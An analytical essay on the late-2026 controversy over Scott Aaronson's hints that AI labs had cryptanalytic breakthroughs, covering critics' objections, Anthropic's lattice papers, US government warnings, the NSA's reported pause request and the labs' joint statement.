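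"Zero-sum thinking", a piece in the *Financial Times*'s Alphaville, called Aaronson's blog post "very annoying". Aaronson seems to have first written that the newspaper had called him annoying, and changed this after a reader quoted the original sentence. On 1 December, Recht published the fullest attack, *Cryptopocalypse*. He condemned the "irresponsible actions of AI companies, cryptocurrency peddlers, and theoretical computer scientists", and called Aaronson a "quantum computing blogger turned AI doomsday preacher".

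Bode (2026), in *Quantum Computing Encryption Circle Jerk*, put more of the blame for spreading the scare on journalists. He linked to stories in *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and the *Financial Times*, whose columnists found the blog post annoying, as examples of "credulous" coverage.

### What the critics objected to

The simplest objection is that nobody could check the claim. Alex Thorn, head of research at the cryptocurrency firm Galaxy, said that the rumours came with no paper, lab announcement or verifiable demonstration, according to EconoTimes' *Galaxy Research Head Alex Thorn Says AI Cryptography, P=NP Claims Lack Evidence* (29 November 2026). Some outside cryptographers had already had Anthropic's results for 13 days when that article appeared, so the lack of public evidence was weak evidence that no result existed. It was still a good reason not to act on the rumours. The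 lattice paper later showed that Aaronson had heard about something real, but on 25 November his readers could not tell whether he had made an honest mistake.

Recht mainly objects that Aaronson, a well-known scientist, gave weight to hearsay. He describes a chain of events that began with the blog post, continued with a Friday post about RSA-2048 and The Guardian's article, and ended with Elon Musk's remark on Sunday. Recht also admits that he himself joked about complexity classes on Saturday, after which anxious people began asking the chatbot Grok to tell them they would be safe.

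The rumours probably didn't begin with Aaronson, because Andrew Curran dated them to about ten days earlier. But they had attracted little attention until Aaronson's remarks, and *Nature* covered them a day after his post. The lattice result shows that his judgement was good on the one point he vouched for. It doesn't resolve the complaint about repeating unverified claims, because much of the public alarm was about RSA, and he had not vouched for any claim about that.

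Recht's own account is careless in places. In *Cryptopocalypse*, he quotes Aaronson's "virtually certain" sentence but leaves out the next one, which opens with a bold "However" and explains how little Aaronson knew about the nature of the results. A reader who knew the post only from Recht's account would think that Aaronson had given no warning about his sources. Recht also dates the post to Thanksgiving, a day after it appeared.

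An expert's reputation can mislead even when the claim is about his own work. In March 2021 Claus-Peter Schnorr, who invented one of the signature schemes Bitcoin now uses, posted a preprint on factoring and claimed in the abstract that his method destroyed RSA. He estimated that factoring an 800-bit number would take about 84 billion arithmetic operations, which a desktop computer could finish in minutes. The public record at the time was an 829-bit number, which had taken the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core. Schnorr could have settled the matter by factoring a number of that size, but he published no such factors. Within days the cryptographer Léo Ducas had programmed the central step and found that it almost never produced what the method needed.

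People took Schnorr's paper seriously because of who he was, and specialists could quickly reject it because it gave a target, a method and an estimate of the computation required. Aaronson's post of 25 November was much more careful than Schnorr's abstract but much harder to test, because it gave none of these details.

The third objection is that alarm does harm. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the RSA rumour spread from social media to local television, that governments put out statements, and that people online told others to fill water jugs and print their documents. The lattice result, the only one Aaronson could vouch for, strengthens this objection because it gave nobody a reason to store water. However, the people who gave that advice were responding to the RSA rumour, and Aaronson had offered his reassurance about the lattice result by 27 November.

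The cost to investors is harder to establish, and Recht gives no figure for it. Wigglesworth (2026) shared a later Alphaville line describing bitcoin as the market's "de facto FUD absorber", meaning roughly that bitcoin takes the losses when investors are frightened. If so, its holders had more to lose from a false alarm than most people who rely on encryption. Other investors gained. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on 30 November, after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that morning for more regulation of frontier AI.

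According to Parekh, this sequence is central to an essay in *The New York Times* by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who argues that the labs profit from panics about AI. Recht goes further and accuses Anthropic of running a "scare campaign". The timing shows that the company could benefit from public fear, but not that it tried to cause it. In its announcement that evening, the company played down the practical effect of the results, which would be odd in a scare campaign. Parekh considers arguments for and against Tufekci's view and leans against it.

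Recht's last objection is that the quantum threat is overstated. He writes four times that quantum computers "don't exist", and says that engineers have never factored a number larger than 15 with one. He dismisses a 2026 claim to have factored 21, because the group used the answer to design its circuit. He therefore considers Anthropic's paper "a total nothing result" that shouldn't be a big deal even in theoretical cryptography.

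This supports Aaronson's own statement that the lattice result was no imminent danger, but it has little bearing on whether he should have written the post. The rumour that frightened people was about a method for factoring on ordinary computers, which would be dangerous even if nobody ever built a quantum computer. Recht also dismisses the theory too quickly. He describes the target as "a very particular proposed post-quantum encryption scheme", but the result concerns the mathematical problem behind two finished standards, one of which already protects much of the web. If he is right that useful quantum computers will never arrive, the paper has no practical importance and the new standards were unnecessary. But organisations are replacing their encryption in case he is wrong, and they need to know how far they can trust the replacement.

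### Aaronson's defence

Aaronson replied to his critics in the post of 30 November. He wrote that readers had asked him directly what he had heard, and that his crime was that he had "refused to lie". He said his rule throughout 21 years of blogging had been to answer every question as openly and honestly as he could, however much people mocked him. He compared himself to someone who hears meowing from a bag and says that there is almost certainly a cat inside. He had also heard rumours that the bag contained venomous snakes and live Ebola, and he couldn't dismiss them but didn't know how far to believe them. He invited his critics to apologise now that the cat was out, though he didn't expect them to.

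The events of that week support Aaronson's claim that he was honest. A major result existed, and he had said that he didn't know its details and warned that the story might have changed as people passed it on. Anyone who called him a bullshitter owes him the apology. But an honest person can still be irresponsible, as Aaronson knew. On 27 November he had described himself as trying to be "both truthful *and* responsible", and said that it was hard.

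His comparison with the bag fits what he wrote on the 27th better than what he wrote on the 25th. In the first post, his forecast about deployed cryptosystems came just before the "bombshells", so many readers reasonably thought he was telling them about a snake. He corrected this two days later by separating the harmless result from the dangerous rumours, on the Friday when, by Recht's account, the RSA-2048 rumour appeared.

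Aaronson could also have declined to answer, which would not have been a lie. He did this on the 27th, when he told his imaginary caller that he couldn't say more on the record. Under his blog's comment policy, in force since July 2024, every comment counts as a private message to him that he isn't expected to publish or answer, so he could have left the questions about cryptography unpublished.

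Refusing to comment can give something away only if people see the refusal. Readers will draw conclusions if a man who answers everything suddenly says "no comment" about codebreaking, but readers of the blog never see the comments Aaronson leaves out. Staying silent would also have been easiest at the start. By the 25th people were "hounding" him, apparently because he had already mentioned the factoring rumour, and he then answered in a new post instead of replying to the people who had asked.

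Aaronson did have some reason to distrust silence. His earlier blog post *Three updates* describes a year when he had stopped talking to journalists. A *Quanta* writer asked to interview him about quantum computing, and he declined and suggested other people. The finished article opened with a long presentation of a claim he considered badly wrong. If experts don't talk, reporters may rely on people who know less. But Aaronson knew that subject thoroughly and could have corrected the error, whereas on 25 November he lacked the facts to correct anyone.

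Aaronson also can't use the lattice result to vindicate everything else he had heard. The result might make his sources seem more reliable in general, but he had told readers that he couldn't trace where the more dangerous rumours came from. Some evidence about other results arrived within days, when Zvi wrote on 5 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had both made non-public advances distinct from the lattice papers. This supports Aaronson's refusal to dismiss the other rumours, but it doesn't confirm the one about factoring.

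The same approach could have gone wrong in 2024. On 10 April 2024, the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted a preprint claiming a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, including versions of plain LWE, the problem Aaronson now expects cryptographers to fall back on. Chen was a serious researcher who had written out the whole argument, and specialists couldn't see at first what was wrong with it. After eight days, two of them independently found an error that Chen could not repair. Aaronson had written about the claim on his blog, and by 19 April he had added an update saying Chen had withdrawn it.

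If Chen had shown the paper only to a few colleagues, several reliable people could have told Aaronson in good faith that someone had broken lattice cryptography, and he might have become "virtually certain" of a false claim. Publication exposed the error in little more than a week, but if the paper had stayed secret, the rumour might have lasted for months. Anthropic's result carried less of this risk because it had a Lean certificate. But on 25 November Aaronson hadn't yet seen any details of the result and was relying on other people's accounts.

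### What a hint gives to defenders and rivals

Even an accurate hint can do harm as well as good. It can give defenders time to prepare before an attack becomes public, but a rival lab or a hostile government can also learn from it that a result exists, and perhaps where to look.

The first post gave defenders little usable information. A bank that read it on 25 November could not tell which system was affected or how soon. It could have listed everywhere it used public-key cryptography and practised replacing it, but that was already good advice. Anything more specific required a guess. A bank that guessed RSA might have hurried to adopt lattice systems, the family that the result actually concerned, while one that guessed lattices might have halted a migration that specialists still recommended. The statement of 27 November was more useful because it made clear that this result was no reason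 to replace anything over the weekend.

A warning from October shows how someone can give defenders more information without hinting at a secret. Torpey (2026) reported in *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'* that Justin Drake's "bunker mode" warning concerned a break of ECDSA, possibly within months in the worst case. Drake defined a break as recovering a private key in, say, a week on existing hardware such as a large cluster of GPUs. He also recommended that owners move their assets to fresh addresses that show only a hash of the public key. An attacker who can calculate private keys from public ones would then lack the public key until the owner spends the money.

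Drake based his warning on AI's breakthroughs in mathematics, so anyone could judge whether his conclusion followed. The precaution would help against any method of recovering private keys, so he didn't need to know whether a particular one existed. He was still accused of spreading FUD, but bitcoin owners could at least act on his warning, which they couldn't do with Aaronson's post.

A specific hint helps a rival more than a vague one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab could search for an attack on any of 50 cryptographic problems at a cost of $1 million each. It values a success at $20 million and gives each search a 1% chance, so each has an expected return of $200,000 and isn't worth doing. The lab then learns that a competitor has succeeded on one of the 50, and estimates its own chance of success on that problem at 40%. If it doesn't know which one it is, the average chance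 per search rises only to about 1.8%, and searching is still expected to lose money. If it does know, a $1 million search has an expected return of $8 million.

By this reasoning, Aaronson's first post gave rivals little information, because "cryptanalysis" covers far too many problems. Charles Hoskinson's hash gave them much more once Michael DeBono guessed the title, which named the target. Cheap AI also makes vague hints less useful. Anthropic's attack on HAWK cost about $100,000, and at that price the lab in the example would already be searching all 50 problems.

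IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) faced this choice in the 1970s. While designing the cipher DES, IBM's researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack shared-key ciphers by studying how small changes in a message alter the encrypted result. Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed in 1994 that the team had known about the technique since 1974 and had designed DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design reasons secret because they would have revealed the technique. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990.

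So an organisation can keep a major cryptanalytic result secret for about 16 years, and the absence of a leak is weak evidence that no such result exists. The secrecy also did harm. Because nobody would explain parts of DES, many outsiders suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness there. The designers had in fact chosen those parts to make the cipher stronger. Other people went on designing ciphers without knowing about the attack, and the Japanese cipher FEAL, published in 1987, turned out to be very weak against it.

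Full publication avoids both problems when the result isn't dangerous. Green, whose case for public cryptanalysis Willison (2026) reposted in July, also argues that people gain real confidence in the mathematical problems that survive it. A hint can't give them that confidence, because nobody can learn from a method they haven't seen.

Recht and Aaronson agree on little else about the affair, but both questioned Anthropic's decision to hold the paper back. Aaronson was puzzled that the company had done so after the rumours started, and Recht wrote that there was "absolutely no need to embargo these results". Recht added that Anthropic employees had presented them on 16 November at a conference at MIT, to an audience that included people from the cryptocurrency business. If so, the company had told a fairly large group and should have expected the news to spread.

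Anthropic may have had good reasons to wait for the outside estimate of what the attack would cost to run. It could still have said over the weekend of 28 November that it would soon publish a theoretical result about lattices, and that the result had nothing to do with RSA. This would have revealed little to rivals, because Anthropic was about to publish the whole method. But people might then have expected the same reassurance the next time a rumour spread, and the company might not have been able to give it.

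## 29 November to 5 December: what was confirmed officially

By 5 December the US government, Anthropic and OpenAI had all confirmed that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography in use today. The two companies added that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice result Anthropic had just published. Nobody said which systems they affect.

### The review group

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) was the first body to put anything on record. According to its website, it reviews advances in cryptanalysis and helps people deal with them. It offers advice on how to disclose a break, communicate with those affected and plan for resilience. Its 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity, come mostly from universities. They include Matthew Green, who had assessed the attack on HAWK in July, and Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM. Lyubashevsky helped design ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so he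 knows the new standards better than almost anyone but also has a reason to want them to survive.

Steve Weis, the Anthropic engineer whose link had drawn attention to the group, had stressed that it was "not an Anthropic group". *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that by 29 November the group had not explained how it would choose incidents or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority. Anthropic did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment.

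Weis did not mention that several members already had Anthropic's lattice results. CIRG disclosed this the next day. The panel could be independent of Anthropic and still depend on it for material. That dependence did little harm because Anthropic published the papers and proofs, so anyone who doubted the panel could check them.

CIRG's statement of 30 November covered only the lattice papers. Besides giving advice on key sizes and hybrids, CIRG recommended "agile" systems, in which operators can quickly replace one scheme with another. The government announced two days later that there were other discoveries, so the statement did not assess them. By 5 December the public had no comparable outside assessment of the findings the labs had kept private.

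### The government's warning of 2 December

On Wednesday 2 December, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote in a joint statement that American "SI" companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". SI stands for Super Intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI.

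That sentence could have referred to the lattice papers, since ML-KEM is in use and Anthropic had published an attack on its underlying problem two days earlier, but the plural "companies" suggested that it covered more. The Financial Times then reported that unpublished breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warning, and the companies settled the question on 5 December.

The agencies, in consultation with the companies, concluded that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". This wording does not rule out a threat that is widespread but some way off, or one that is immediate for a few targets. It is also only a "current assessment" of a fast-moving field. The agencies therefore wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly. This policy was already under way, as President Trump had signed Executive Order 14412 in June to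 speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography.

The NSA issued a separate notice the same day to the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which include those that hold classified information. It told them to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Reuters could not immediately reconcile this with the calmer joint statement.

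The two are at least compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread. The notice went to people whose secrets may have to last for decades, so they are most at risk from traffic recorded now. This explanation is an inference from the notice's wording and audience, and it does not establish how serious the discoveries are for anyone else.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also published guidance telling operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government has not approved, some of them widely used to secure websites. The list does not indicate what the discoveries were, because a method can lack approval for many reasons and an instruction to remove unapproved methods would make sense during any hurried upgrade.

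Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare" and had surprised him (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Other specialists urged calm, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*. They said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still adopt the new algorithms quickly.

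### Eight companies and one briefing

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government within hours. In a two-sentence joint statement, which Anthropic published, they supported the call to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards, urged organisations to "accelerate the migration as soon as possible", and said they were working to help. The statement mentioned no discovery, and a company could have signed it without knowing anything about the private findings. The companies' support matters in practice because they run much of the world's cloud computing and make its main browsers and phone software, so they can upgrade many users who will never read a government notice.

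Cloudflare, at least, knew something. In an interview on Tuesday 1 December, the day before the warning, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his hunch was that "this isn't over", and that new mathematics found by AI would force people to change the cryptography they use. He suggested that everyone preparing for "post-quantum" cryptography had perhaps really been preparing for "post-AI" cryptography.

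Prince also told Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, that the breakthroughs the labs had announced so far were "notably absent" of anything that would compromise modern encryption. He said people would have to review any such result very carefully and share it with critical parties before publication. On Wednesday he wrote on X: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He didn't say when the briefing happened. His remarks on Tuesday covered only announced results, so they would have been accurate even if he had already been briefed.

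*AI #197* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another remark by Prince, that there are "things worse than" cracking RSA-2048. The remark names no system and is true in general, so it does not necessarily describe what Cloudflare had learned. Prince gave better evidence that a finding existed than Aaronson did on 25 November, because he said his own company had received a briefing, but he told the public no more than Aaronson had about the finding's content.

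Investors reacted to the warning without knowing what it covered. Bitcoin fell by as much as 14% on Thursday 3 December, to its lowest price in more than two years, according to Nolan. The fall reflects how frightened investors were and doesn't establish whether Bitcoin's signatures were at risk.

Christopher Soghoian (2026), who works on privacy and national security, criticized the same lack of detail in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. He complained that the government would not name the affected encryption and that the experts who could explain the matter were staying quiet. He argued that carrying out a major technical upgrade in a panic is expensive. He wanted the government to brief outside cryptographers, let them talk, and have NIST, not the NSA, speak for it.

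A good reason to prefer NIST for that job is that the NSA protects American systems but also spies on foreign ones, so it can gain from a flaw that stays unfixed. The government handles such conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which weighs the value of keeping a flaw secret against the safety gained by disclosing it. Soghoian thinks the process is biased toward secrecy. This time, though, the NSA was urging people to move away from older cryptography, which is hard to explain as an attempt to preserve its access.

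### The request to pause research

On 3 December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's account of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request when Faisal wrote on 4 December.

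The NSA reportedly made the request weeks earlier, before the online rumours about RSA began. If so, the agency was reacting to what the labs had told it, not to Aaronson or Elon Musk. Anthropic published its lattice papers after the request, so the pause either did not cover finished work of that kind or did not prevent its publication.

In the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote on 6 December that the private talks between the administration and the labs had started even earlier, in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had reported much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. According to the copy of the article that interstice (2026) posted on the forum LessWrong, the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear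 whether all of the labs had paused.

Accounts of how much choice the labs had also differ. In VandeHei's version, the administration "asked". On 7 December Soghoian updated his post to cite a Reuters report on a shutdown of AI cryptography research, which he said the NSA had "already imposed", and on rules the agency had proposed for future work. The companies' own account does not make clear whether they received a request or an order they could not refuse.

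### The statement of 5 December

On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that "in recent months", while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies had promptly reported them to the government, and these were the discoveries the government had referred to on 2 December.

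The advice was to change algorithms rather than just install an update, partly because patching a single program can't fix a flaw in the mathematics.

The companies said that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". They also said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Outsiders cannot check these last two assurances while the findings stay private, but the companies would be embarrassed if anyone found the same weaknesses and showed that the assurances were false.

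Anthropic and OpenAI defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They did not announce a pause or mention the NSA's reported request. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

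These measures limit who can learn from the existing work and who can repeat it with the companies' models. They would not stop labs elsewhere from making the same discoveries, and the companies acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs".

The companies' most informative commitment may be to bring their own move to post-quantum cryptography forward "from several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. NIST's draft timetable would have allowed RSA and ECDSA until 2035. Such a rushed migration is expensive and disruptive, so it is better evidence than any description that the people who know the details take them seriously. It also suggests that they think they have months, although the companies would have wanted to follow the government's advice anyway.

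Some investors found the statement reassuring at first. The Rupture Brief reports that bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. It also notes that the companies had not said whether elliptic-curve mathematics, on which Bitcoin's signatures depend, was affected.

### Goldwasser's case against slowing down

In defending their research, the two companies cited an article that Shafi Goldwasser had published the day before. Goldwasser is an MIT professor who won the 2012 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that, on the evidence available, the mathematical basis of digital security was not crumbling.

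Goldwasser supported caution in disclosing discoveries, which she distinguished from slowing down discovery itself. In her view, anyone who finds a result that could threaten systems in use should share it responsibly, since experts need time to assess it and put protections in place. She welcomed closer coordination between the labs, security agencies and cryptographers for that purpose.

She opposed the second for two reasons. People trust modern cryptography because researchers have attacked it openly for decades, so less research would mean less reason to trust it. Also, nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If legitimate researchers stop, their adversaries may carry on, and defenders would then learn about a weakness only when someone used it. Soghoian also said that telling the labs to stop would be unwise and wouldn't work anyway.

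Goldwasser's second reason assumes that adversaries would make the discoveries independently, but they might steal them instead. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress of its own. If adversaries would be years behind without theft, a lab that finds an attack has created something worth stealing, and a pause could gain time. If they would be only months behind, a pause would mostly take away defenders' head start. Nothing on the public record shows which is closer to the truth.

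Her first reason also applies better to published research than to the findings at issue. Restricting the findings is an example of the caution she recommends, but they will benefit science only once the companies disclose them.

Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and Fortune disclosed that interest alongside the article. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of CIRG, also lists an affiliation with Duality. The field is small, and several of the people who urged calm in these weeks had some ties to one another, though neither connection to Duality makes the argument wrong.

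### Why move to the systems just attacked?

On Wednesday the government told everyone to adopt the main post-quantum standards faster. This advice can look absurd because on Monday Anthropic had published an attack on the mathematical problem those standards are based on.

On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It also said NIST and the cryptography community urgently needed to re-evaluate their projections given what AI can now do.

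The specialists were comparing risks, using reasoning CIRG had set out on 30 November. The attack on the replacement lattice systems is theoretical and, as Ryan had also stressed, changes nothing at the key sizes in use. A far smaller quantum computer would break the older systems, which were already due to be replaced.

In a made-up example, an old system has a 20% chance of being broken within ten years, and a new theoretical result raises its replacement's chance from 2% to 5%. The replacement is now more than twice as risky, but keeping the old system is still four times as risky as switching. A hybrid that forces an attacker to break both would have only a 1% chance of being broken if the two failures were independent, but they might not be, because a powerful enough quantum computer could break both.

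The private findings strengthen the case for moving to the post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI said that these standards do not share the weaknesses they had found, so an organisation that switches would avoid those weaknesses. This argument depends on the companies' statements being accurate. The threat from quantum computers is a separate reason to migrate, and it was already sufficient before any AI lab reported anything.

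The advice to keep systems agile follows from the same uncertainty. An organisation that spends the next year replacing RSA with ML-KEM, but makes ML-KEM just as hard to remove, would face the same problem again if someone greatly improved the lattice attack.

### Aaronson's words and the official record

| What Aaronson wrote | On record by 5 December | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labs were sitting on "one or more bombshells" (25 November) | Two labs had separately found weaknesses that they were not publishing | Existence confirmed; severity not public |
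| AI-discovered algorithms "will break currently deployed cryptosystems" (25 November) | Weaknesses in some cryptography in use, but no announced break | Still a forecast |
| A major theoretical result was coming and posed no imminent danger (27 November) | The lattice papers, after which NIST remained confident in its standards | Confirmed |
| He could not dismiss more dangerous rumours (27 and 30 November) | Findings unrelated to the lattice papers exist | No specific rumour confirmed |
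| The "Factoring in P" rumour, which he did not vouch for (apparently 24 November) | No affected system named | Neither confirmed nor denied |

Aaronson had written about "the AI labs" in the plural, which the lattice papers could not support because Anthropic alone was responsible for the lattice result. In its statement of 5 December, OpenAI confirmed that it was also withholding a finding about cryptography, which supports the plural.

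The companies refused to give exact dates, and "in recent months" does not strictly prove that either lab had its finding by 25 November. Reports that the NSA had intervened weeks earlier make this very likely, but they come from unnamed sources.

It is also unclear whether Aaronson had heard about these findings. The "specific information" he described on 27 November fits the lattice paper, and he said he could not trace the other rumours, so his claim may have been true of more results than he knew about.

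ZeroHedge exaggerated when it accused the labs of "hiding" results, because Aaronson had said only that they were "sitting on" them. The new statements make the accusation look partly accurate. The labs now say openly that they are withholding their methods and that they consulted the government on what to disclose and when, so they are being deliberately secretive towards the public but not the authorities.

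The agencies and the companies have confirmed that cryptography in use has undisclosed weaknesses, which is much more alarming than anything in the lattice papers. The official descriptions do not specify how serious these weaknesses are, and they could range from a modest saving in an attacker's work to a complete break. On 25 November, Aaronson had told readers to look elsewhere for news about their Bitcoin wallets. By 5 December, no official source had told them whether ECDSA was affected.
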